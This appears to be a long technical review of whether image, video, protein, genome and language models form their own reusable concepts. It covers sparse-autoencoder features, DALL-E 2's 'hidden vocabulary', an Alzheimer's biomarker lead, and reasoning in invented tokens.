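Many video generators have no codebook. *AC3D* (Bahmani, Skorokhodov et al., 2024) describes a common design. An autoencoder compresses the video into a grid of continuous vectors, shrinking it by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. The generator starts from random noise in this grid and removes it over many steps, a process called diffusion. Such a model has no numbered tokens that could stand for a style of lighting or a way of cutting, so any units it has for these must be patterns in its activations.

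### Latent actions

A video shows what happened but rarely records what anyone did to cause it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Genie learned a code for this missing information from unlabelled internet videos. The basic method trains two networks together:

$$a_t = g(x_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t).$$

The first network, g, takes two successive frames and represents the change between them with a code a_t, called a latent action. The second, f, takes only the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. Training reduces the prediction error.

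The code must come from a short list, because otherwise g could encode the whole next frame in it. With eight codes, for example, g can pass on only three bits. In a video of a platform game, f can predict from the earlier frame that the hills will stay where they are, but not whether the player will jump. The best use of the three bits is therefore to distinguish jumping from running and standing still.

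Genie's codes have no names, but *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that their effects are consistent, so a user can learn what each one does by trying it. But according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the codes are specific to the environment Genie learned from, and a jump learned in a platform game does not carry over to a racing game.

Later systems apply the idea to robots. *From Video to Control* (2026) describes a second stage that uses recordings with known robot commands to link each latent action to real movements. In the simplest case, the link is a dictionary. Some newer systems no longer use a short list of latent actions. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) infers a continuous vector for each change between frames, and *DreamX* (2026) reads latent actions from the inner layers of a video generator.

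Latent actions are the clearest case here of reusable units that a model formed without labels, but the ones people have identified are movements such as "left" and "jump". A code could also record irrelevant changes that are hard to predict, such as camera shake. *RepWAM* (2026) tries to capture more meaningful actions by describing changes between semantic representations of the frames instead of changes in raw pixels.

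### What the entries stand for

In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens that matter for a given concept. They trained a classifier to recognise 1,000 categories from picture tokens, then calculated which tokens most affected its answers. These tokens often lay on a distinctive detail, such as an animal's eyes or a bird's red crown.

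The researchers checked this by covering the matching patches in other pictures. Covering about 42 patches per picture reduced one image-recognition network's accuracy by 46.6 percentage points. Covering about 64 patches chosen only because their tokens were common reduced it by 41.9 points. Another network's accuracy fell by less than ten points in both cases, so the effect depends on the network.

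The same method revealed a bias in the image generator DALL-E mini. When the prompt mentioned only "a doctor", tokens typical of its pictures of white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture, compared with 2.32 for tokens typical of Black doctors. In every case, the researchers chose the concept first and then looked for its tokens, so they could not have found a concept that has no name.

Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, compared the tokens from five tokenisers with people's labels for objects, parts and sub-parts in photographs. They conclude that tokens mostly represent parts of objects, but the evidence is thin. With the Chameleon model's tokeniser, guessing the most likely part from a token was right 4.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for whole objects and 1.7% for sub-parts. On another measure, how much a token reduces uncertainty about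 the label, parts scored lowest for all five tokenisers.

An entry may also have no meaning of its own. *OpenGaFF* (2026) examined a system for 3D scenes in which the same entry responded to a red apple, a green apple and parts of the background, and several entries responded to one toy chair. The paper's own method, which encourages each location to rely on few entries, produced one entry for the apple and another for the chair. So whether entries look like concepts depends partly on how engineers train them.

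### Do picture tokens form a language?

Chan and colleagues also tested picture tokens for statistical signs of language. In English, a few words such as "the" are extremely common and most words are rare, so giving common words short codes saves space. The average saving was 34.9% across the human languages in the study and 2.9% for picture tokens. Nearly the whole vocabulary of picture tokens appeared within the first hundred pictures.

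This is weak evidence either way about whether the tokens form a language. Engineers try to use all codebook entries evenly to avoid codebook collapse, and an evenly used codebook can't be compressed this way. A word-like distribution would not be conclusive either. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites research that found one in image codes, but notes that city populations follow a similar pattern.

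In a more relevant test, the researchers trained the same grammar-learning program on English captions and on tokens from the captioned pictures. Its final uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely words for the captions and about 672 equally likely tokens for the pictures. But the program read each picture row by row, as if it were a sentence, which separates a patch from the one directly below it. A better description of two-dimensional structure might reduce the uncertainty for pictures.

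Grid tokens have some structure. Swapping the tokens for a cup and a plate should roughly swap their places in the picture, and new arrangements can depict new scenes, as with the tiles of a mosaic. But individual tokens mostly don't make a stable contribution, since the same fragment can belong to fur in one picture and grass in another. None of the picture codes discussed so far has passed all three tests for a language.

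### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

The best-known claim that an image model had its own language was about written words. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often produced gibberish when a picture was supposed to contain text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then entered the gibberish from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. Text from a picture of two whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood.

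The two researchers also combined phrases in one prompt. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" seemed to mean bugs, and when they wrote a prompt in which the bird phrase was "eating" the bug phrase, DALL-E 2 produced some pictures of birds eating bugs. They concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

They acknowledged that the bug phrase produced bugs only about half the time, that the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects, and that reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation to find. They did not report how many attempts failed. DALL-E 2 drew something for any input, so a long enough search was bound to turn up some strings that seemed to have a meaning.

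Word fragments are a plausible explanation for the successes. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* explains that DALL-E 2 splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so "apoploe" may become "apo", "plo" and "e". If such pieces are common in the Latin names of birds, they could push the picture towards birds. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* points to Apodidae, the scientific name of a bird family. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the network reading the prompt gives the phrase nearly the same vector as "bird", which fits this explanation.

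The explanation is incomplete, because removing single letters changed the pictures in specific ways. Even so, the phrases don't work well as a language. The Conversation notes that they did not reliably combine, and their apparent meanings were familiar things such as birds and vegetables. DALL-E 2 did not treat English quite like a language either. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that it could draw both meanings of an ambiguous noun in one picture, such as the animal and the piece of sports equipment for "bat".

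### Features inside image generators

Sparse autoencoders allow a more open search because nobody has to choose the concepts first. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on activations from SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, as it processed 1.5 million prompts. They examined four parts of the network and found that one mainly affected composition, another objects and details, and another colour and style.

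Changing the features changed the pictures. In one test, the researchers generated a pig and a bunny from nearly identical prompts. They then moved features from the pig's area of the image into the process generating the bunny, which produced an animal with traits of both.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) examined how an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, turns noise into a picture. At the first step, when the output still showed nothing recognisable, the model's features already indicated roughly where objects would appear. Early on, the researchers could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture. By the middle stage the layout was fixed, but strengthening a "cartoon" feature still changed the style. In the last stage, such interventions affected only fine texture.

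These features influence the output and work across many pictures, which is good evidence that they are real units of the model's code. But the labelling would miss unfamiliar concepts. Tinaz and colleagues used software to outline the objects in each generated picture, and named a feature after an object only if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. A feature for something like the balance between two figures would probably get no name or the wrong one.

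Tools that translate activations into words have the same weakness. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated picture tokens inside vision-language models into independent components without converting them to words. It found components for both meaning and position, and a list of related words conveys position poorly.

### Camera movement

Bahmani and colleagues tested whether a video generator with 11.5 billion parameters represents camera movement. They had trained it on videos and text without giving it camera positions, but linear probes could still read the camera's direction and position from its activations, most accurately in layers 13 to 21 of 32. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves, so working out how far it has moved requires some information about depth, which the model probably also represents. The generator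 determined the camera's movement in about the first tenth of the noise-removal process, long before details such as moving hands.

Some models that process video lose information about camera movement. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) probed the part of Qwen2.5-VL that processes images and video for a language model. Camera movement was easiest to detect in an early layer and harder to detect in later ones, which the study attributes to training that aligns the features with language. Making a code easier to put into words may therefore remove some information that matters to a filmmaker.

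Researchers have barely begun to search for less familiar concepts in film. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features for objects, scenery and actions in models that analyse video, but standard sparse autoencoders did not detect them consistently from one frame to the next. In September 2026, *EraseSAE* (2026) reported that no earlier work had applied sparse autoencoders to text-to-video diffusion models.

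None of these studies shows that a feature or token is a new concept. The features and tokens that researchers could describe have familiar names, and nobody has tested whether the unexplained ones help with new pictures, reappear after retraining or can be taught to people.

### Finished works and the skill of making them

Painting involves deciding what to put down first, waiting for a layer to dry and scraping off what failed, so even a perfect code for finished pictures would not capture the whole skill. Different orders of brush strokes can produce the same picture. Where the picture doesn't reveal the order, no amount of training on it can recover that order, because of the data processing inequality.

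A diffusion model also works in stages, moving from layout to style to texture. Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes, so a model that removes noise has to settle the large shapes first. The resemblance to a painter who blocks in large shapes first is superficial, because the model's order comes from how noise hides detail, and the model adjusts the whole picture at every step instead of adding strokes.

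Film preserves more of how it was made, because every cut is visible in the result. A model can learn the usual length of a shot and that a close-up often follows a character's glance. But it can't learn from the alternatives the editor compared when choosing a cut, because the finished film leaves them out. These might include forty rejected takes, or a version in which the scene began ten seconds earlier and confused the test audience.

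Videos of painters at work would help because they show the order of the strokes, and a latent action model might learn to divide the footage into reusable movements. Project files from editing software would also help, since they could show rejected takes. None of the studies above looked for the order of brush strokes or the choice of a cut, so they don't directly support the idea that a model has compressed painting or filmmaking into tokens.

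### How synthetic pictures and video enter training

Some synthetic video comes from 3D software, which can render the same event from many angles and record exactly where each camera was. Real footage seldom includes this information. Software that estimates camera positions often fails when people or objects move, so, as Bahmani and colleagues point out, the main collections of video labelled with camera positions show mostly static scenes. They mention two systems that learned camera control from synthetic scenes filmed from several viewpoints. Such data can teach a model a great deal about perspective and movement, but only in the kinds of scene that the software's developers built.

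Image generators supply another share. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier on generated pictures. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, trained to do in a few steps what the original does in many. Developers also use models to write captions for real photographs, which brings more human vocabulary into the data. Training on generated pictures risks model collapse without fresh data or good filtering.

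A generator can arrange the entries in a fixed tokeniser's codebook in new ways, but it can't add entries, however many pictures it makes. Unless developers retrain the tokeniser, a new visual concept would have to appear in those arrangements or in the activations of the model that predicts them.

Filtering is harder for art than for chess or mathematics. A program can check whether a shadow falls in the right direction, but whether a film cut works depends on how viewers react. The verifier therefore has to be a person or a model trained on people's ratings, which biases the selection towards what people already like.

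## What genome and protein models represent

Whether a protein works doesn't depend on what people think of it. Over billions of years, natural selection has removed genetic variants that worked too badly. The surviving sequences contain many regularities that nobody designed and that biologists have only partly described, so they are a good place to look for concepts that people lack.

### How DNA and proteins become tokens

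DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Many genes, which are stretches of DNA, contain instructions for making a protein, which is a chain of up to 20 kinds of amino acids. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

DNA models differ in how they divide the DNA sequence into tokens. Evo 2 and HyenaDNA read single letters. The Nucleotide Transformer mostly reads fixed six-letter groups, of which there are 4⁶ = 4,096. DNABERT-2 uses learned fragments. Its tokeniser starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring fragments that occur together most often, so common strings get their own tokens.

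Fixed groups shorten sequences but are sensitive to where the reading starts. In groups of three, ATGGCATTC becomes ATG, GCA, TTC. Adding a C at the front gives CAT, GGC, ATT, C, so every token changes even though the original nine letters keep their order. Learned fragments also shorten sequences, but they reflect how often a string occurs, not what it does. Under all three methods, a token is just a short string of letters, so any unfamiliar concept would have to be in the model's activations.

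Protein models usually read one token per amino acid. ESM-3 also reads tokens for the protein's shape, which come from a learned codebook like those used for pictures. In *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, Steenwyk compared ESM-3's features with those of ESM-2, which reads only amino acids. The two models shared 78% of their features, against 14.2% expected by chance. The features that responded most to shape tokens were even more likely than others to have a counterpart in ESM-2, so the extra codebook did not produce a new set of concepts.

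### Mostly natural data

The nonprofit research organisation Biohub (2026) says it trained its protein model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that many protein models train by predicting hidden amino acids. This can teach a model about a protein's shape even though it is trained only on sequences. For example, two amino acids may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. The two positions then change together across thousands of related proteins, so a model can use one to predict the other.

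*From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, cites evidence that in some parts of a protein model's attention layers, up to 63% of the strongest connections linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. According to the review, this correlation does not prove that the model relies on shape for its predictions.

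These models are trained mostly on natural data, so they are a better test of whether learned codes go beyond human concepts than of whether synthetic data produces such codes. One exception is ESM-3, whose developers added predicted structures and machine-generated sequences to its training data. Its large overlap with ESM-2 suggests that these additions did not transform its features, though Steenwyk's comparison was not designed to test that.

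Machine-written sequences also lack the guarantee that natural selection gives. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a sequence written by an earlier model, Evo 1.5, came from a prompt that had been associated with antibiotic resistance. The probe scored 0.599, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that a label taken from the prompt does not establish what the generated sequence does. A model trained on sequences labeled this way could learn a category that exists only in the labels.

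### Features in DNA models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small version of HyenaDNA. One feature responded to the letter C, so it only identified the input token. Others matched sites where known proteins attach to DNA and help control nearby genes. These features are more interesting because the model was trained only on the human genome, with no labels for the sites.

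The sparse autoencoder for Evo 2 has 32,768 features at one layer. Some respond to the parts of genes that code for proteins, and some to promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene. The best-known finding is a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. This feature has to distinguish viral DNA from the bacterial DNA around it. Learning to do so is a substantial achievement for a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA, but biologists had the concept of a prophage long before.

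When Guntoro and colleagues looked for antibiotic resistance genes in Evo 2's activations, they found features associated with resistance, but these were less consistent than probes trained on labelled examples. Evidently a model can carry information about something without having a single clear feature for it. Searching only the features could therefore miss unfamiliar concepts too.

### How InterPLM matches features with known biology

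In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) developed a systematic way to compare a protein model's features with existing knowledge. They trained sparse autoencoders with about ten thousand features on each of the six layers of an eight-million-parameter version of ESM-2, then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database.

The method treats each feature as a detector. Precision, P, is the share of the amino acids it picks out that really belong to the concept. Recall, R, is the share of the concept's occurrences that it finds. The two combine into a single score,

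$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Ordinary recall penalizes features that are more specific than the database's annotations. One feature responded to just two amino acids in a region of a certain enzyme family. Both were always in that region, so the feature's precision was perfect. But the region is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was only 0.011 and its F₁ about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F₁ to 1 for this feature.

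A match between a feature and a concept required an F₁ above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The second set matters because ten thousand features and 433 concepts make more than four million possible pairs, and some will fit one set by chance.

Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, and they covered up to 143 concepts. The model's individual neurons had at most 46 matches in a layer and covered at most 15 concepts. Simon and Zou then scrambled the model's parameters and repeated the analysis. The scrambled model had no features for the biological concepts, but it still had hundreds that were strongly associated with single kinds of amino acid, so a feature for one amino acid is not evidence that a model has learned any biology.

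Across the layers, Swiss-Prot supplied labels for fewer than 20% of the features. To describe more of them, the researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins on which a feature was strong or weak and had it describe the pattern. They tested each description by having Claude predict the feature's strength on other proteins. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72, which is good for an automatic method but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The predictions also drew on Swiss-Prot's notes about the proteins, so they depended partly on what people had already written down.

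### A description for every ESMC feature

Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports 16,384 features in ESMC, ranging from simple chemistry to the shape of whole proteins. That number is a setting of the sparse autoencoder used to find the features, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* offers dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features and explains that a small dictionary may have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc, iron and calcium.

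A group of AI agents based on GPT-5 wrote a description of each of the 16,384 features from the proteins on which that feature was active. Feature 7, for example, marks one position in a pattern that biologists already knew. The pattern repeats every seven amino acids in coiled coils, a common structure in which helices wind around each other.

Feature 9 is harder to summarise. It is active in about 51 million of 208 million proteins, and it responds to the repeating pattern of collagen (the main protein in tendons), to segments that cross cell membranes, and to stretches rich in two particular amino acids. Its description lists these patterns without making clear what they have in common. They may share an unnamed property, or the autoencoder may have grouped unrelated patterns together.

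*ESMC SAE Features*, the table of feature descriptions, includes a warning that the descriptions may miss the nuances of features with complex meanings. A language model can write a fluent description of almost any set of examples, so having a description for every feature does not show that people could use the descriptions to sort new proteins as the features do.

The features do help a classifier with kinds of protein it was not trained on. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used them to classify enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They left out one of 60 classes at a time, trained a classifier on the others and tested whether it could assign the missing enzymes to the correct one of seven broad groups. The feature-based classifier was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6%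 for one based on short runs of amino acids and 14.3% for guessing.

This comes close to the test of combination for a language, since familiar features were informative about enzymes from an unfamiliar class. But the researchers' classifier combined the features, so the result does not show that ESMC's own code has a grammar. The test also used seven human-defined groups, so it could not have revealed a new one.

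### Geneformer and the missing regulatory logic

Geneformer takes cells as input instead of sequences. Each token is a gene, and the input lists a cell's genes in order of activity. scGPT is a similar model that also receives the activity levels as numbers. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models.

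Geneformer had 82,525 live features, meaning those that became active at least once in a test. Its 18 dictionaries could hold at most 82,944, so this total, too, mainly reflects the size of the dictionaries. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and checked whether they overlapped with known groups of genes in five databases more than expected by chance. This was true of 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. These percentages are not comparable with InterPLM's, because an overlap of a few genes is a much looser requirement than an F₁ above 0.5.

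The features also affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-labelled features one at a time. In the median case, this changed the output for genes linked to the feature 2.36 times as much as the output for other genes.

None of this shows that Geneformer represents which genes control which. Umbrellas and wet pavements often appear together, but opening an umbrella does not wet the pavement. Genes can likewise be active together because a third gene controls them both. Some genes make transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect this control:

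1. He used data from an experiment in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time in human cells. He chose 100 of these genes, including 48 for transcription factors with known targets.
2. For each gene, he gave Geneformer 20 of the altered cells and recorded which features changed compared with unaltered cells.
3. For each transcription factor, he checked whether the features that changed were linked to the genes it is known to control.

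Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. The changes matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, far below the preset success threshold of 30%.

The autoencoder may have produced only three matches because it was trained on a single type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The new one produced five matches, but none of the original three was among them, which looks more like chance than better detection of the same knowledge. He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself.

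That conclusion is probably broadly right, but the test could have missed some real knowledge. The database of known targets is incomplete, and on average fewer than three features responded to each altered gene, which left few chances for a match. The result is still evidence against the idea that such a model has compressed the skill of genome editing, because editing requires predicting what a change will cause, and knowing which genes tend to be active together is not enough to do that.

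### From an unmatched feature to new biology

Geneformer has 39,284 features without a database match. A missing match has at least four possible explanations, so these features may not all be candidates for new biology.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or an artefact | Retrain the autoencoder and try new data | The feature disappears or its examples share nothing |
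| A gap in the database | Search other databases, protein structures and published papers | Specialists recognise the pattern |
| A mixture of known things | Predict the feature's strength from labelled features | A few labels account for most of it |
| A discovery | Make a prediction that the other explanations do not, then run the experiment | The prediction comes true in new material |

Comparing features across models is a useful check for noise. In Steenwyk's study, features shared by ESM-2 and ESM-3 were much better at identifying the working parts of proteins than features found in only one of them. Kendiukhov used a different check and found that at least 95% of the unmatched features tended to be active alongside matched ones. He notes that this is weak evidence because nearly all features belonged to one of a few large groups. He thinks most unmatched features are not random noise,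 but nobody has shown that they are biologically meaningful.

Database gaps are common. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features that had no Swiss-Prot label but responded to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* searched more than 20 sources and also compared protein structures. It found features more fine-grained than any database entry, and proteins with a recognisable structure but no label for it. Such findings improve the databases but don't add a concept that people lacked.

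ESMC's feature 9 may be a mixture, which a larger dictionary might split into three ordinary features.

A feature that fits existing data well also needs to be tested on fresh data before anyone can claim a discovery. If someone tested all 39,284 unmatched features for a link with a disease and none had one, about 1,960 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Researchers could test a feature in the laboratory by changing what it responds to, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the predicted effect follows. Even a confirmed feature would still need a separate test of whether people can learn it.

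Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. An "unknown" in this sense can be a concept everyone has, such as "surprise" in their example of a study of headlines. They also define a concept in practice by its description in ordinary language, so their method isn't designed to find concepts that are hard to put into words.

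### Findings that researchers followed up

The clearest attempt to turn a model's feature into a medical finding concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, processes these fragments letter by letter, along with tokens for methyl groups, chemical tags on the DNA that are linked to gene activity. A classifier built on the model's activations could detect Alzheimer's from blood samples.

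*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire and its partners investigated what the classifier was using. With a sparse autoencoder, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with fragment length. They had expected methyl groups to matter most, since earlier work had linked them to Alzheimer's. Researchers were already studying fragment length for cancer detection, but nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

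They then tried to do without the model by calculating seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average, for each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful in the original group of 81 people, combined them in a simple formula, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

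| Information used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Of the three, fragment length did best on its own, but with only 25 people the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the ranking could change in a larger study. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data. Goodfire says this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that transfers badly to new datasets would also score this low.

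Goodfire says that fragment length might reflect the disease or some other difference between the samples, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. The finding is therefore a promising lead that has yet to be confirmed as a biomarker. Fragment length is a familiar concept, but the model supplied a new link between it and a known disease. Eleven measurements were enough to express much of that link in human terms.

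The human protein TMEM65 is a case with stronger laboratory support. It is linked to disease of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, but its function used to be unknown. In Benchling's interview *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, one of ESMC's developers, discusses the ESM Atlas, a map that places proteins near each other when they look similar in ESMC's features. The atlas placed TMEM65 near proteins that transport ions, and Candido says other researchers' experiments have since shown that it exchanges sodium for calcium. He does not say the atlas prompted those experiments, so the case is better evidence that the atlas is accurate than that it contributed to the discovery.

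Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that the atlas also grouped several kinds of gene-editing protein with very different sequences, including Fanzor proteins from complex organisms and TnpB proteins from bacteria. Biologists already knew that these two are related. The group also contains uncharacterised proteins, which would be a better test of whether the model goes beyond what biologists know.

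Many other leads have yet to be followed up. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features for known causes of heat resistance in small antibodies, along with amino acids that nobody had linked to it before. Hu, Cheng and colleagues list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes, but they found these by searching for known types of protein region, not by following up unexplained features. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), which presents a software library that includes a sparse autoencoder for DNA models, states that its tool is not yet "fully validated" for biological discovery.

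Candido thinks protein models have probably learned things scientists don't know, and calls ESMC an "alien intelligence". The first claim is plausible, but an unknown fact need not involve an unknown concept. The finding that TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium was new to biologists, but they already had all the concepts needed to state it. A model could learn thousands of such facts and still use much the same concepts as a biologist.

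### Does successful design require a concept?

A model's ability to generate working sequences might suggest that it has learned why they work. Biohub used its models to design proteins to attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 15% and 88% of the designs attached to their target, depending on the target and the type of design. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases. Biohub says its model has "internalized" the rules of protein function deeply enough to generate working proteins.

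The low similarity rules out simple copying, and success rates this high would be very unlikely without some general knowledge of proteins. But the designs came from a system that combined a language model, a second model that predicts shapes, and a search through many candidates. Laboratory tests then identified the designs that worked. The result does not show where in this system the relevant knowledge lies, or whether any single unit represents it.

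A designer can also succeed by following patterns without knowing why they work. A cook who has read thousands of recipes might know that baking powder goes with flour, and invent new cakes that rise, without knowing that the powder releases gas. The cook would run into trouble in unusual conditions, such as on a high mountain, where the gas expands more and the usual amount of powder is too much. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together and have not learned the underlying physics. Such a model's limits would show up in cases where the patterns common in nature lead to a different answer than the physics does.

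Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to one protein family. A generic feature is the better candidate for a concept of what makes proteins work, because it has to be useful in many settings. If changing the feature altered the model's predictions in the same way that the corresponding physical change altered real proteins, including ones that fail, that would be good evidence that the model has such a concept. If this match held only within one family, a memorised pattern would be the simpler explanation.

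Besides writing sequences that work, anyone designing or editing a genome must also predict side effects in different kinds of cell and decide when a change is too risky to make. Natural genomes contain little direct information about these side effects and risks, because most harmful mutations died out with the organisms that carried them. A model trained on them can learn that a variant is missing but not what it did. Experiments that alter genes and record the consequences can supply that information, and Kendiukhov suggests building them into the training of future models from the start.

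## Reasoning in invented tokens and in vectors

Codes for pictures and proteins describe things that exist before a model processes them. A language model must also store intermediate results while it works out an answer, and most models store them in ordinary words. A model that reasoned in a code of its own could use units that no person chose.

When a language model reasons in text, its last layer holds thousands of numbers before each token is written, but only the chosen token returns to the first layer. Later tokens can also draw on earlier activations, but each layer can only read those from the same layer. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss of information among six common reasons to expect models that reason in vectors.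 One of its seven counterarguments is that reasoning in natural language may work so well that moving away from it would take a lot of training.

Written reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computation, because the model has to produce every word. Researchers have tried replacing it with either short sequences of invented tokens or vectors.

### Sixty-four tokens without a meaning

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), by three researchers at IBM, describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The method adds 64 new tokens, labelled A to Z and then AA, AB and so on, to an existing language model. Their embeddings start out random, so the tokens have no meaning at first. After training, the model answers a question by writing a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens between two markers, then a reply in ordinary language. Between the markers, the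 software blocks the model's ordinary tokens.

The hard part is giving the tokens a use. Training starts with a warm-up of three rounds on 600,000 examples, and each round has two phases:

1. The model sees a question, a readable chain of thought, a row of invented tokens and the correct answer, in that order. An attention mask, which determines what earlier text the network can use at each point, lets the invented tokens draw on the question and the written reasoning. The answer can draw on the question and the invented tokens, but not on the written reasoning.
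2. The written reasoning disappears. The model generates a row of invented tokens from the question alone and then trains on the question, its own row and the correct answer. This phase is called self-distillation.

In the first phase, the written reasoning can affect the answer only through the positions of the invented tokens. In the first round, the researchers fill those positions at random, with every token equally likely. From the second round on, the model chooses the tokens while it can still see the written reasoning. The second phase prepares the model to work without seeing the written reasoning.

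Reinforcement learning follows. The model makes several attempts at each question, and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores the answers from 0 to 10. Each score R_k is then compared with the others in its group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four answers score 5, 7, 7 and 9, their values of A are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the best attempt more probable and the worst one less probable, including both the invented tokens and the words of the answer. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its state after the warm-up.

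### How much can pass through

The attention mask limits how much the answer can depend on the written reasoning. Let X be the question, C the written reasoning, Z the row of invented tokens, H the activations at their positions and Y the answer. Once X and Z are fixed, C can affect Y only through H, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(C;Y \mid X,Z) \le I(C;H \mid X,Z).$$

The answer can therefore reflect only as much of the written reasoning as the activations hold. A longer row has more activations, so the row's maximum length also limits how much of the reasoning can reach the answer.

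This bound applies to the activations, not the tokens. In the first round the tokens are random, so the letter F carries no information about the reasoning, though the activations at its position may carry a lot.

After training, a full sequence of 128 tokens, each chosen from 64, can hold at most 128 × 6 = 768 bits. But the model can also use the activations at those positions to produce its answer, and these may reflect further computation that isn't recorded in the tokens. Someone who knew exactly what each of the 64 tokens meant could therefore still miss much of the reasoning.

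The choice of token seems to matter. Ramji and colleagues tried vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens, and accuracy rose with vocabulary size, then levelled off and fell slightly. If the model had needed only extra positions to compute in, a single token repeated many times would have worked as well as 64 different ones.

### Nearly as accurate with far fewer tokens

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. The token counts include the reasoning and the answer.

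| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| One repeated "pause" token | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6% | 169 |
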